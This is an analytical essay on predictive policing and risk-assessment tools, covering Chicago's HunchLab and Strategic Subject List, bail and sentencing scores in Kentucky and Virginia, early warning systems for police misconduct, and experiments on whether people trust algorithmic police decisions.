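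HunchLab's own effect is easier to isolate because the software chose locations partly at random. It divided the city into boxes about 300 metres across and estimated the risk of violence in each. For every eight-hour shift, it then picked four boxes in each police beat (a small patrol area within a district), with better odds for riskier boxes. The department encouraged commanders to have officers spend an extra 10 to 15 minutes in the nearest box when they had no calls to answer. Kapustin and colleagues used location data from police cars to compare 34,884 boxes that officers saw with similarly risky boxes that they didn't.

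Showing officers a box increased the time police spent there by about 12 seconds per shift. The increase was about 25 seconds in Englewood and similar in the 9th district. If one car had spent an extra ten minutes per shift in one of a beat's four boxes, the average increase per box would have been two and a half minutes. The data may miss some of the officers' response because they exclude officers on foot. Officers may also have learned where the risky boxes were and visited them on other shifts, which would make the lottery's effect look smaller.

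Each extra minute of police time seemed to reduce gunshot alerts in and around a box by 22%, but this estimate is also too uncertain to rule out no effect. At that rate, Englewood's 25 seconds would reduce alerts near the flagged boxes by around 9%. Unless officers had followed the forecasts much more closely in February, the forecasts can explain only a small part of a 62% fall.

*Abolition by Algorithm* claims that algorithmic predictions helped cause that fall, which it places in the district and period where police followed them most. The dates don't support this, because the fall was in February and the researchers measured uptake only from mid-May to October. Their 62% estimate also covers the whole package of changes rather than the predictions alone.

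Management is a more plausible explanation, though the study can't separate the effects of the briefings from those of the cameras and sensors. Arrests that began with an officer watching a camera rose immediately in both of the first two districts. Total arrests rose by 26% in the first month in the 11th district, but there was no detectable rise in Englewood, where the commander, Kenneth Johnson, also encouraged officers to have friendly contact with residents, such as by checking on elderly people. In an analysis of Chicago's districts over more than a decade, changes of commander were associated with changes in shootings, stops and use of force, but not in total arrests.

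Officers nearly everywhere made little use of HunchLab, and even the highest uptake was tiny. This is a more accurate description than Kapustin and colleagues' conclusion that some commanders were "simply not following the playbook". The researchers found no sign that commanders ignored the forecasts because patrols did less good in their districts, but the estimates for single districts are noisy.

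RAND, a non-profit research organisation, evaluated the same centres in 2019 and estimated that they reduced monthly shootings by 8.7% across a wider group of districts, with a particularly large fall in Englewood. It also found that staff did not discuss the forecasts very often. RAND credited the centres with making police more aware of events and quicker to respond, according to Route Fifty's *How tech helps Chicago keep a lid on crime* (2019). Kapustin and colleagues object that RAND's method can be badly biased when districts join a programme at different times and benefit by different amounts.

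Neither team's estimate shows that the forecasts themselves prevented many shootings. Kapustin and colleagues also disclose an interest in the result, because they worked with the University of Chicago Crime Lab, whose staff served as the centres' analysts until the city hired its own. Critics quoted in The Chicago Maroon, the university's student newspaper, argue that Chicago has long misused data to advance policing agendas during waves of murders, and that private labs with access to city data receive little public oversight.

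The later arrest figures support those critics more strongly than the forecasts do. Six months after the first centres opened, drug arrests in the six districts were 72% higher than the researchers would have expected without the centres. Police may have made drug arrests as part of their response to gangs. But after 11 months, these arrests were still 58% higher than expected, and the programme, which was introduced to prevent shootings, was no longer associated with a clear reduction in shootings.

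Ajay Sandhu and Pete Fussey interviewed British officers for *The 'Uberization of Policing'?* (2021) and found that many understood how errors and biases in police data could distort a prediction. Many were sceptical as a result, and a few were reluctant to use the software. Officers may therefore ignore a forecast because they have considered reasons to doubt it, and not only because they lack discipline.

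### Judges who followed the score when they agreed with it

In 2011, after its jail and prison population had grown substantially over a decade, Kentucky required judges by law to consider a risk score when deciding bail. Judges were to release defendants with low or moderate scores without requiring money up front, but they could overrule the score.

If every judge had followed the recommendation, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that it rose by four, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years was lower than before the reform. The typical judge required money bail from about two-thirds of the people who, under the law, should have been released without it.

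The Intercept (2020) reports that release without bail rose by 13 points in the early months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Megan Stevenson, who carried out the research, told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways". Total releases rose less, probably because many of the defendants released without bail would otherwise have paid it and gone home. Avoiding the payment is still a real benefit for someone with little money.

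Virginia's judges changed their decisions more than the totals suggest. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free up prison beds, legislators wanted the lowest-risk 25% of non-violent offenders to get probation, other community sentences or shorter jail terms. From July 2002, courts statewide used a points score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences for whom the sentencing guidelines would otherwise have recommended jail or prison. The score counted factors such as age, sex, employment and past convictions. If it fell below a cut-off, a ticked box on the judge's form recommended an alternative punishment.

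Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared otherwise very similar people just on either side of the cut-off for a diversion recommendation. Those who narrowly qualified were six percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter, so the recommendation did affect sentencing. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people who received it, and the incarceration rate across all eligible defendants barely changed, from 81% to 82%.

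These results are compatible if judges became harsher with people who had high scores. Suppose a court sentences 50 low-risk and 50 high-risk defendants, and previously locked up 40 from each group. If it now locks up 37 low-risk and 43 high-risk defendants, the scores have changed several people's sentences, but the total is still 80. This change might have reduced crime, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

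This is partly because judges and legislators wanted different things. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so the tools gave them high scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy and continued to do so. Judges may also lose their jobs if someone they release commits a serious crime, whereas voters rarely notice when someone is locked up needlessly. Kentucky elects its trial judges, and Virginia's legislature decides every eight years whether to reappoint them.

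Some Virginia judges diverted around 20% of the low-risk offenders who came before them, while others diverted almost 70%. Garrett and Monahan, in *Judging Risk*, also found that judges in Virginia varied widely in their use of risk assessment and were divided in their opinions of it. A lack of local treatment or probation places may explain some of the gap, but diversion was low even in many of the state's largest counties.

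Selective use can also increase racial inequality. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence of this across Virginia as a whole, but in the courts that responded most to the scores, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for white defendants. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores.

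Judges don't always use their discretion to be harsher than a tool's designers intended. Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could only extend the range of recommended sentences upward, by as much as 300%. Yet incarceration rates and sentence lengths fell overall after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have given judges political cover for a lighter sentence, but they can't confirm this.

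Results elsewhere are also mixed. According to an opinion article in The Hill, pretrial detention fell dramatically in New Jersey after the state adopted a risk tool, but rose in Lucas County, Ohio. New Jersey adopted its tool as part of a much broader bail reform, and governors who supported the change appointed its judges, so the drop can't be attributed to the tool alone.

### Forecasts that led to street stops and arrests

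In 2012 the police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tested forecasts of property crime. Some districts received the forecasts, while similar districts used ordinary maps of past crime. Priscillia Hunt, Jessica Saunders and John Hollywood evaluated the trial for RAND in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014) and found that property crime did not fall significantly in the districts with forecasts.

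Commanders were supposed to meet every month to agree what officers should do in the predicted places, but the meetings didn't happen. In one part of the city, officers used the burglary forecasts to decide where to carry out low-level enforcement. They stopped people there for breaking minor local rules or looking suspicious, checked their records and asked them for information about burglaries. If someone who had committed a minor offence also had serious convictions, officers could arrest them for the minor offence.

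The trial was small enough to miss a moderate effect, and the police carried out only part of the plan, so it doesn't prove that forecasts can't reduce crime. The missing part was the decision about how to respond to the forecasts, and without it officers fell back on stops and record checks.

Chicago police presented the Strategic Subject List partly as a way to warn people at risk of being shot and connect them with services, but its use departed from that purpose. *Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared 426 people on an early version of the list in 2013 with similar people who weren't on it. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

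The most likely explanation is that detectives consulted the list when looking for suspects. District commanders had received little guidance on what to do with the names, so using them as leads was the obvious choice for police. This may have helped detectives find the right people or drawn suspicion to people because they were listed, and we can't tell which from arrest records. The list had no measurable effect in protecting the people on it.

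The list later grew far beyond its original purpose. In 2016 the police chief blamed the city's gun violence on about 1,400 people. By then researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology were building models that scored almost everyone police had recently arrested, and one version covered 398,684 people. According to Filter's *The Lessons of Chicago’s Disastrous “Crime Prediction” Experiment*, the city's Inspector General found in January 2020, soon after the police had ended the programme, that records confirmed only 16.3% of the people in that version as gang members. One district commander believed the figure was 95%. The Inspector General also found that officers had received minimal training and that anyone in the department could look up the scores.

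The police also used the programme as one of ten possible criteria for an initiative that singled out repeat offenders for arrest and prosecution. From 2015, officers recorded in arrest reports whether a person had a score, so prosecutors could see it too.

Filter argues that hundreds of thousands of people were exposed to intensive policing and harsher punishment. That probably overstates the harm, because the police said they paid attention only to scores above 250, and having a score didn't always lead to a visit. The article acknowledges that nobody has measured how much the scores changed enforcement or prosecution. The evidence that the list failed to prevent shootings is stronger than the evidence about how many people it harmed.

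### Goals too small to change who is policed

Some tools could not have reduced policing even if officers had followed them perfectly. In Chicago, HunchLab picked four boxes in every beat on every shift, however safe the beat was. It could move a patrol car a few streets but couldn't send it to another neighbourhood or leave a beat without patrols. Chicago is so segregated that most beats contain residents of mainly one racial group, so the software had little influence over which groups saw the most police. This reduced the risk that the forecasts would widen racial gaps, but also prevented them from narrowing existing ones.

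*Abolition by Algorithm* makes a similar criticism of the courts. Salib argues that even Virginia, which openly set out to imprison fewer people, aimed to divert only 25% of its non-violent offenders, when better predictions might have allowed it to divert many more.

A larger diversion target wouldn't have solved Virginia's immediate problem, which was that judges ignored more than half of the recommendations to divert people with the lowest scores. They would probably have been even less willing to divert people with higher scores. A modest target can also be sensible when predictions are weak. Stevenson and Doleac tried to build a better tool from Virginia's data, but it explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended. Both tools could still sort many defendants by risk.

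### Should anyone be able to overrule the tool?

Salib's answer to poor uptake is to give tools "bite". He would make an algorithm's patrol directions as binding as orders from a senior officer. For sentencing he offers three versions, each stricter than the last:

1. Judges could depart from the recommendation only by explaining why in writing.
2. Judges would also have to state their own estimate of the person's risk, and the courts would later compare these estimates with what happened.
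3. Judges could not overrule the algorithm for any reason.

He would introduce the strictest version only after the public had seen that judges' discretion did more harm than good.

Virginia's experience suggests that even requiring judges to explain why they rejected a tool's recommendation might help. Judges there already had to explain any sentence outside the guidelines, and they stayed within them about 80% of the time. But for low-risk defendants, the state counted both diversion and the normal jail or prison term as following the guidelines, so a judge could ignore a recommendation of diversion without explaining why. The state could easily have required an explanation for any sentence other than diversion for these defendants. Stevenson and Doleac doubt that risk scores can deliver reform without a meaningful penalty for departing from them.

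Asking judges for their own estimates would work less well than it seems, because the courts could check those estimates only for the people judges released.

Critics of police technology expect institutions to use any tool in ways that fit their existing habits. They think a ban on overruling the score would move discretion elsewhere. In Virginia, a prosecutor or probation officer fills in the score sheet, and the result is available during plea negotiations. If a low score guaranteed diversion, a prosecutor who wanted a prison sentence could make the defendant ineligible for scoring by bringing a charge with a compulsory prison term. Legislators could also change the cut-off after a notorious crime.

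Evidence from Kentucky, Virginia and Chicago can't settle this disagreement, because all three let people disregard the tool. A binding system could help test the two views. If Salib is right, Kentucky's release rate would rise by about 37 percentage points and stay there. If the critics are right, it might rise at first, but then charges would become more serious, scores would gradually rise or officials would change the cut-off. A state that tried a binding rule should therefore publish data on charges, scores and the cut-off, starting from before the rule began, as well as the number of people released.

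Salib accepts that an algorithm would send some harmless people to prison, but argues that judges already do this, and that letting them overrule the algorithm makes errors more common. The evidence from Virginia supports this only weakly, because judges who spared young defendants with high scores weren't necessarily misjudging the risk. Many believe that young people are less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac think earlier studies may have overestimated judges' errors for this reason.

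They also simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation. The table compares the simulated effects on defendants under 23 with those on older defendants.

| Effect on young defendants, relative to older ones | What happened | With full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being locked up | +4 percentage points | +15 percentage points |
| Length of sentence | +12% | +53% |

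The published version, Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), concludes that if judges had strictly followed the tool, there would have been less incarceration overall but longer sentences for young people. A binding rule would have achieved the legislature's goal by removing leniency toward the young that many people would want to keep.

A rule could instead stop judges from jailing people with low scores while leaving them free to release people with high ones. Overruling a low score is nearly always a mistake, while overruling a high one is much closer to being right half the time. Suppose a tool rates 1,000 people as low risk, and 50 of them would offend if released. If judges overrule it at random and jail 300, they prevent offences by 15 people and needlessly jail 285. Even judges who were twice as good as chance at spotting the 50 would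 needlessly jail 270. Now suppose the tool rates 200 people as high risk, and 100 of them would offend. If judges release 50 of the 200 at random, 25 will offend and the other 25 will be spared needless jail.

This one-way rule limits Salib's plan, because some of his largest reductions in detention depend on locking up very risky people whom judges now release, to offset any crime by the many others who would go free. In the New York bail research he cites, police rearrested 62.7% of the riskiest 1% of defendants, yet judges had released nearly half of that group. If judges could keep releasing them, a state would have to accept a smaller cut in detention or some extra crime.

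Letting judges release some people rated high risk would also help to reveal the tool's errors. Officials can see that a low-risk rating was wrong if the person offends after release, but they can't see that a high-risk rating was wrong if nobody can overrule it and the person is locked up. Without that discretion, officials would after a few years have new data on every kind of defendant except those whose ratings always led to detention.

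Some errors need correcting before any decision takes effect. Chicago's database still contained people whom the police were supposed to have removed. In the West Midlands, developers found a coding error in the Most Serious Violence model only after the ethics committee questioned the model's accuracy. Even if a binding rule prevents judges from rejecting a score on a hunch, people should be able to challenge a false record or a miscalculated score. The police or court would therefore have to show people their scores and the facts behind them.

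A police department could fairly easily get officers to follow the tool's predictions by ordering them to spend ten minutes in each flagged box and checking their cars' location records. But Shreveport's officers did go to the predicted places, and the harm came from what some of them did there. A binding patrol order would also need a rule about stops, such as a ban on using minor offences as a reason to question people.

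Forbidding a kind of stop is less risky than ordering a stop. If the tool is wrong, a ban may cause an officer to miss a weapon, whereas an order leads directly to the search of an innocent person. But officers could evade a ban by misreporting their reasons for a stop, as with New York's three-point rule.

A department could keep testing a binding rule with a lottery like HunchLab's. It could suspend a ban on low-yield stops for a small, randomly chosen set of shifts, while still requiring legal grounds for every stop, and compare those shifts with the others on how many weapons officers found and how much crime residents reported. If officers found almost nothing in the extra stops and crime was no lower, the department would have good reason to keep the ban. The test would burden the people stopped on those shifts, so it should be small and have a fixed end date.

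## Tools that predict police misconduct

Early intervention systems use police records to identify officers who may commit misconduct. They complicate the claim that police data tools are ethics-washing, because their stated aim is to change how officers behave. American departments have used them for decades, and most federal court agreements to reform a police department require one. Newer systems predict misconduct better than older ones, though still not very well. There is much less evidence that either kind prevents it. Chicago announced its first system in 1994 but has yet to launch the one that a court order now requires.

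### From records to a supervisor's desk

The software checks officers' records, which can include complaints, uses of force, car chases and sick leave. It flags some officers to a supervisor, who may arrange training or counselling, or do nothing.

Older systems flag anyone who reaches a fixed threshold. The University of Chicago's Center for Data Science and Public Policy, in *SFPD EIS* (2018), set out the rules that San Francisco used. The software flagged an officer for any of these:

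- a shooting or other discharge of a weapon
- three uses of force in three months
- three complaints from the public in six months, or four in a year
- five warning signs of any kind in six months, or six in a year, counting such things as lawsuits, collisions and vehicle pursuits.

Thresholds are easy to understand, but they ignore circumstances. Police in Charlotte, North Carolina, applied the same limits to officers working the midnight shift in a high-crime area and officers working mornings in the business district. A threshold also can't show which of two flagged officers is more worrying. An officer who knows the limit is three uses of force can avoid a flag by not reporting the third.

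A learned model replaces fixed limits with patterns from past records. Researchers choose an outcome to predict, such as a complaint that investigators uphold within the next year. They give an algorithm officers' records up to a certain date and what happened afterwards, and it finds combinations of facts that tended to come before that outcome. The model then ranks the whole department by risk, and the police decide how many of the highest-ranked officers to follow up. Carton, Helsby and colleagues, in *Identifying Police Officers at Risk of Adverse Events*, built such a model for Charlotte from 432 facts about each officer, including sudden rises in arrests and recent calls to suicides.

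Models that learn to predict misconduct depend on the department's own decisions about which cases count as misconduct. As the Center for Data Science and Public Policy points out, if a department never rules against its officers, the model can't identify any of them as high-risk.

### How often the flags are right

In Charlotte, the learned model correctly flagged 48 officers, about 12% more than the 43 correctly flagged under the old thresholds. It wrongly flagged 427, about 32% fewer than the 624 under the thresholds. Even so, only 10.1% of the model's flags were correct, compared with 6.4% under the thresholds. Choosing names at random would have been right 5.5% of the time, because 83 of the 1,509 officers in the comparison had an "adverse event" in the following year. Carton and colleagues also counted preventable injuries and car accidents as adverse events, so a flag could be counted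 as correct because an officer had crashed a patrol car.

San Francisco's thresholds produced 1,333 alerts from 2016 onwards. A sergeant reviewed them and passed on 941, of which 61 (6.5%) were correct. The share was the same before the review, so the sergeant did no better than dropping alerts at random. Supervisors there rarely acted on alerts, so few of the apparent errors can be cases where a supervisor stepped in and the officer improved.

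Much of the trouble came from a rule change in January 2016, when San Francisco began to count pointing a gun as a use of force and the number of alerts tripled. Alerts based on pointing a gun were right about 5% of the time, compared with 14% for the others. Some officers took pride in receiving alerts, which they saw as proof of hard work.

The center's model was right about 21% of the officers it flagged, compared with 8% for the existing system, but those figures cover different periods. When both systems ran over the same months, the model was right in 16% of its alerts and the existing system in 9%. The center was comparing its own model with a system it hoped to replace, but the old system's results are poor even without the comparison.

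The most detailed study, *Predicting Police Misconduct* (Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig, 2024), used records of 12,000 to 13,000 Chicago police officers a year from 2010 to 2018. The aim was to predict which officers would have a complaint upheld within two years for on-duty misconduct, such as excessive force or an improper search. About 1.9% did. The study scored each officer with a model trained only on data from other officers.

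The 5% of officers ranked riskiest included 22% of those who later had such a complaint upheld. The researchers then used a much simpler ranking, by the number of complaints against each officer in the previous two years, and the top 5% included 16% of this group. A random 5% of officers would have included about 5%.

| City | Method | Officers flagged | Flagged correctly | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
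| Charlotte | Thresholds | 667 | 43 | 6% |
| Charlotte | Learned model | 475 | 48 | 10% |
| San Francisco | Thresholds and sergeant's review | 385 | 32 | 8% |
| San Francisco | Learned model | 266 | 55 | 21% |
| Chicago | Number of complaints | 632 a year | 36 a year | 6% |
| Chicago | Learned model | 632 a year | 53 a year | 8% |

The rows are comparable only within each city, because the studies defined misconduct differently. In Chicago, a simple spreadsheet count identified roughly 70% as many officers as the learned model. Stoddard and colleagues estimated that setting up the count would cost about $500,000, while building a model would cost up to $5 million. They estimated that the model would save the city only about $150,000 a year more than the count in investigations and lawsuits, though this excludes the benefit to residents whom officers would otherwise have mistreated.

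The choice of algorithm matters less than which complaints the police keep on record. Chicago upheld only about 3% of on-duty complaints. A model that used every complaint identified 16% of the officers who later had one upheld, compared with 9% for a model that used only upheld complaints. But counting unproven complaints may be unfair to an officer who did nothing wrong.

Officers also object that the systems punish those who make the most arrests. In Chicago, an officer's activity and assignment explained 41% of the variation in risk scores, but when researchers removed that part of the score, 72% of the officers originally flagged were still flagged.

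Better investigations also improved the predictions. Around 2017 Chicago introduced body cameras and overhauled its complaints agency, and investigators upheld a larger share of complaints. A model built on records from after these changes flagged 181 officers whom a model built on earlier records did not, and 22% of them went on to have a complaint upheld.

### What acting on a flag can achieve

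Most misconduct comes from officers who don't look unusually risky. Chalfin and Kaplan, in the study that Salib cites, estimated that replacing the riskiest 10% of officers would cut misconduct by 4% to 6%. On the later Chicago figures, replacing the riskiest 5% with average officers would cut the number of officers with an upheld complaint by about 17% (the riskiest 5% make up 22% of that number, and their replacements would add back 5%). The two studies covered different groups of officers, which may explain part of the gap. A city also couldn't fairly dismiss 632 people on a prediction when about 579 of them would have no such complaint upheld in the next two years.

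Departments normally offer training or counselling instead, so the benefit depends on how well that works. Stoddard and colleagues assume a course that reduces misconduct by 20%. If the riskiest 5% of officers, who account for 22% of misconduct, take it, misconduct across the department falls by 4.4%. If the police choose officers by counting complaints, it falls by 3.3%. If everyone takes the course and it works equally well for everyone, misconduct falls by 20%, so prediction is useful only when a department can't afford to train everybody.

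The assumed 20% comes from a randomised trial of training that taught officers to notice when they might be misreading a situation. The training reduced use of force by 22% and also reduced discretionary arrests. In another trial, supervisors talked through a recent case with each officer. Use of force fell by as much as half over six weeks, and arrests fell by about a sixth, but complaints from the public didn't detectably change. These results are encouraging for training, but neither trial measured what a flagging system adds, and less use of force doesn't necessarily mean less misconduct.

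Evidence on the systems themselves is older and weaker. In a federal study of Miami, Minneapolis and New Orleans, published by the Office of Justice Programs, each city's programme appeared to reduce problem behaviour. Carton and colleagues note that complaints fell in some departments with such systems, but that this may be because officers avoided contact with the public. Less contact would be an improvement for someone whom an officer would have stopped for no good reason, but not for someone who needed help.

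Nashville became the first department to deploy the University of Chicago center's model, in autumn 2017, and Charlotte followed in March 2018. *Human Lessons Learned Implementing Early Intervention Systems in Charlotte and Nashville*, by Naveed, Ackermann and colleagues, describes the changes that police asked for. Nashville's early lists contained too many officers who went on to commit only minor violations, so the team retrained the model to predict offences serious enough for dismissal or a suspension of several days. Charlotte's earlier thresholds had at one point flagged nearly two-thirds of its officers in a year, more than supervisors could handle. Under the new system, one supervisor at headquarters reviewed the riskiest 5% each month and decided which cases to send on.

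Complaints in Charlotte fell from 189 in 2016 to 158 in 2018, according to The Daily Beast's *Can a new algorithm prevent police brutality*. The model ran for less than ten months of that period, so it can't account for much of the 16% fall. Naveed and colleagues planned a better test, to compare the later conduct of officers just inside the top 5% with that of officers just outside it, much as Stevenson and Doleac did with defendants in Virginia. In 2024 Stoddard and colleagues still listed finding out which interventions work as a research priority.

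### Chicago's long delay

When Chicago announced BrainMaker, its first system for predicting police misconduct, in 1994, it kept the software out of the disciplinary process. A union leader still called it "another form of Big Brother", according to the Chicago Justice Project.

Since March 2019, Chicago has been under a consent decree, a court-enforced agreement to reform its police, which requires an early intervention system. The University of Chicago Crime Lab, where Stoddard and colleagues work, built one at no cost to the city. After a Minneapolis officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, Mayor Lori Lightfoot promised to start using it within 90 days. PBS's *Police misconduct alert system never implemented in Chicago* reports that she did so in only one police district. The Crime Lab's director told the police it was ready for the whole city in May 2021, but police leaders moved the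 staff meant to run it to patrol during a surge in crime, and the city later scrapped it.

In November 2024 Chicago hired Benchmark Analytics to build a replacement. The company's founder is a former police officer and former mayoral chief of staff, and the city could find no records of a competitive process, as WTTW News reported in *Chicago Paid $2.7M for System Designed to Flag Officers With Multiple Complaints* (2026). The city paid $2.7 million, more than five times what the Crime Lab's researchers thought a simple complaint count would cost. The police expect to launch the system by the end of June 2027, more than eight years after the decree took effect.

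They expect to flag about 4% of staff each year and think those people will account for roughly a quarter of all investigations. This is plausible given the Crime Lab's results, but it means about three-quarters of investigations would involve someone the system hadn't flagged.

In April 2026, the court monitor's *Independent Monitoring Report 13* (Independent Monitoring Team, 2026) placed all 23 of the decree's paragraphs on early intervention at the lowest of three levels of compliance. The city had shown that it was paying for the system, but the vendor was still developing it. The next report, in October, found that the police had fully complied with 32% of the whole decree, up from 25%, and that a shortage of staff was still a critical problem (WTTW News, *CPD Now in Full Compliance With 32% of Consent Decree* (2026)). The earlier system had stopped because staff were moved to patrol,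 so new software alone may not be enough.

Identifying some high-risk officers takes little prediction. Chicago's civilian oversight agency said last year that one officer had been the subject of 76 investigations in six years. Any complaint count would have put him at or near the top of the list, but the department lacked a supervisor willing to act on it. Hecke (2026), in *Chicago cop with most complaints jailed on domestic battery charge*, reports that investigators recommended a 30-day suspension over a domestic incident in 2020, and that an interim police superintendent intervened to get it cut to 15 days. In August 2026 a judge ordered the officer held on a new domestic battery charge, which a court has yet to decide.

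### Minneapolis and the language of wellness

Minneapolis had an early intervention system from 2009. A federal report in 2015 found that the police used it unevenly, hadn't automated it and saw it as a wellness programme instead of a way to hold officers to account, according to MinnPost's *Would an updated early intervention system help MPD avert excessive force incidents* (2020). The report recommended an overhaul. In June 2020, two weeks after George Floyd's murder, the Star Tribune's *Early warning system to weed out troublesome Minneapolis officers* (2020) found that the improved system didn't appear to have launched. "It was a joke," said a member of the committee that was meant to help carry out the federal reforms, in The Marshall Project's *Before George Floyd's Death, Minneapolis Police Failed to Adopt Reforms* (2020).

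That failure concerns the older plan. The police announced a deal with Benchmark in June 2020, but more than a year later a city council member still wanted to withhold the money until there was a solid plan. The city announced a five-year contract for a new system in May 2024, and its website now describes such a system as in use.

The new system sounds much like the one that federal reviewers criticised. Mayor Jacob Frey said it would identify officers showing signs of stress, trauma or burnout, according to MPR News's *Minneapolis launches system to intervene if MPD officers appear to be struggling* (2024). The Minneapolis Police Department's policy, *2-203 Early Intervention System* (2025), says the system is meant to "promote career growth" and support staff. Chicago has likewise added "support" to its system's name and promised not to use it for discipline or promotion. PBS attributes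 the decision on discipline to strong opposition from the police union.

Some evidence supports treating misconduct as partly a matter of wellbeing. In the Crime Lab's study, officers at the highest risk of on-duty misconduct were 3.7 times as likely as the average officer to face a complaint about off-duty behaviour, such as domestic violence or drinking. Counselling might help with both, and officers may accept a flag more readily if it doesn't threaten their jobs. But a department can provide plenty of counselling without changing how its officers treat people. Minneapolis and Chicago could guard against this by publishing how many flags led to action and how often the flagged officers later drew complaints or used force.

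### Blocked reform, or blame for individuals?

Supporters can read this history as a useful tool that police managers and unions obstructed. Chicago's managers clearly did so in 2021, when they took away its staff. Unions have had a less direct influence, by opposing discipline and negotiating limits on old records. Stoddard and colleagues cite a review of 178 union contracts, at least 87 of which restricted the use of an officer's disciplinary history, sometimes by requiring the department to destroy it. Since unproven complaints improve the predictions so much, these clauses would weaken any system. Poor record-keeping does the same. In December 2025 Chicago's inspector general found that gaps in disciplinary records from 2016 to 2021 made it harder to identify officers at risk, as ABC7 Chicago reported in *Record keeping of disciplinary actions against CPD officers is inconsistent* (2025).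 The police say they have since introduced a new case management system.

Critics can reply that the tool would not change ordinary policing even if it worked perfectly. A model built to predict misconduct isn't designed to flag an officer whose stops are lawful but almost always fruitless. Ranking officers by risk also can't show whether the department as a whole is improving, because there will always be a riskiest 5%, even if every officer makes twice as many stops as the year before.

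An experiment in Charlotte supports the critics' focus on situations. Carton and colleagues tried to predict which police dispatches would end in an adverse event. A model given only facts about the incident, such as how long the officer took to arrive and whether the officer had started the encounter, predicted about as well as one given all the facts. Without the incident facts, the model did no better than chance. The researchers used a sample in which one dispatch in ten ended badly, when the real figure is about one in 10,000, so the model's accuracy wouldn't carry over to daily use. But incidents started by officers, which a department can choose to reduce, seemed more likely to go wrong than responses to emergency calls.

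Individual officers still matter. Research cited by Stoddard and colleagues found that high-risk officers who moved to another district continued to receive complaints at higher rates. Differences between officers help explain who commits misconduct, while the number and kind of encounters help explain how much of it occurs.

By a rough calculation, making fewer stops may prevent more misconduct than training the riskiest officers. If a department made 100,000 stops a year and 1% involved misconduct, training the riskiest 5% of officers would prevent about 44 of the 1,000 cases, based on the Chicago figures. Making 42% fewer stops, as the New York study suggested was possible for weapon stops, would prevent 420 if every stop carried the same risk. The number could be lower if the dropped stops were less likely to involve misconduct, but it would have to fall almost tenfold to match the effect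 of training.

Chicago faces this choice over traffic stops. Its oversight agency found that members of one tactical team broke department policy in 23 separate stops, and police leaders want to suspend the officers and their sergeant for a combined 330 days (WTTW News, *Suspend CPD Officers, Sergeant Repeatedly Accused of Making Improper Traffic Stops* (2026)). They may well deserve it. In April 2026, the city and the state attorney general were still considering whether to add requirements on traffic stops to the consent decree. If they don't, the city could punish this team without preventing other teams from making the same kinds of stop.

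The response to a flag from an early intervention system can change ordinary policing too, since both training trials reduced arrests as well as force. Police could also add up the scores by unit. When Carton and colleagues did this in Charlotte, they found much higher risk in some divisions and units than in others, and suggested training whole groups. A high score for a tactical team would give the police a reason to question the commander who decides what the team does, including how many drivers it stops.

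## Do data-driven tools make policing more accepted?

Ethics-washing works only if it persuades residents, voters or city councillors to think better of the police. There is some evidence that it can, but that evidence is weaker than many critics suggest. In experiments, people don't generally rate an algorithm as fairer than an officer, and several cities have dropped tools after years of criticism.

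The claim is easier to check as four predictions, each of which could turn out to be wrong.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Adopting a tool raises trust in the police or political support for them | Trust rises no faster than in similar cities without the tool |
| The tool protects the police budget | Budgets change by about the same amount in cities with and without it |
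| The tool weakens demands for larger change | Campaigns to shrink the police or repeal laws do just as well where police adopt it |
| The tool outlives proof that it doesn't work | Police drop it soon after a critical evaluation, and because of it |

The comparison with other cities matters because a police force may buy software in the same year that it appoints a popular chief, and either could make policing more accepted. One prediction can also hold while another fails, because a tool that few people have heard of might help a chief defend the budget without changing residents' view of the police.

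### Do people prefer an algorithm to an officer?

In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) asked 1,598 people in the United States about a hypothetical police plan to search everyone in a small part of a city for weapons. Each participant read one of four versions and rated how fair the procedure was from 1 to 7.

| Who decides whether to search | Average fairness |
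|---|---|
| An officer alone | 4.51 |
| An officer who usually relies on the algorithm | 4.74 |
| An officer who uses the algorithm and always does a full analysis too | 5.02 |
| The algorithm alone | 4.50 |

Only the third version differed significantly from the others. It scored about half a point more than the officer alone, partly because people expected it to be more accurate. Ratings clearly rose only when the officer also did all the usual work, which is a problem for a police force that buys software to save time. Participants were judging a written description, so a force could win the same approval by promising a full human review and then not carrying it out, which would be a clear case of ethics-washing.

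British participants were less impressed by algorithms. Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial fairness?*, gave each of 642 UK residents one of two stories. In one, a sergeant decided whether to stop and search men who looked suspicious. In the other, an inspector decided whether to send more officers to a crime hotspot. The decision came either from the officer's experience or from an algorithm, and it turned out either well or badly.

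Participants trusted the hotspot decision about three-quarters of a standard deviation less when an algorithm made it, a large difference, but their trust in the stop and search decision did not depend on who made it. Hobson and colleagues suggest that people already know about bias in stop and search, and may therefore be more open to a machine making the decision. They write in their summary that people saw the algorithm's decisions as less fair, but they found no significant difference in fairness overall. Participants thought the algorithm slightly fairer than the officer for the stop and less fair for the hotspot. Police in England and Wales mostly use algorithms for decisions like the hotspot one, where participants trusted the algorithm less.

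Some results of the same experiment are encouraging for companies that sell these tools. People who had just read about an algorithm were more supportive of police algorithms in general, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, although the averages show that this increase came entirely from the stop-and-search story. Support was also higher when the algorithm had succeeded than when it had failed. A favourable story about a tool can therefore improve people's opinion of a technology they know little about, at least for the few minutes the experiment lasted.

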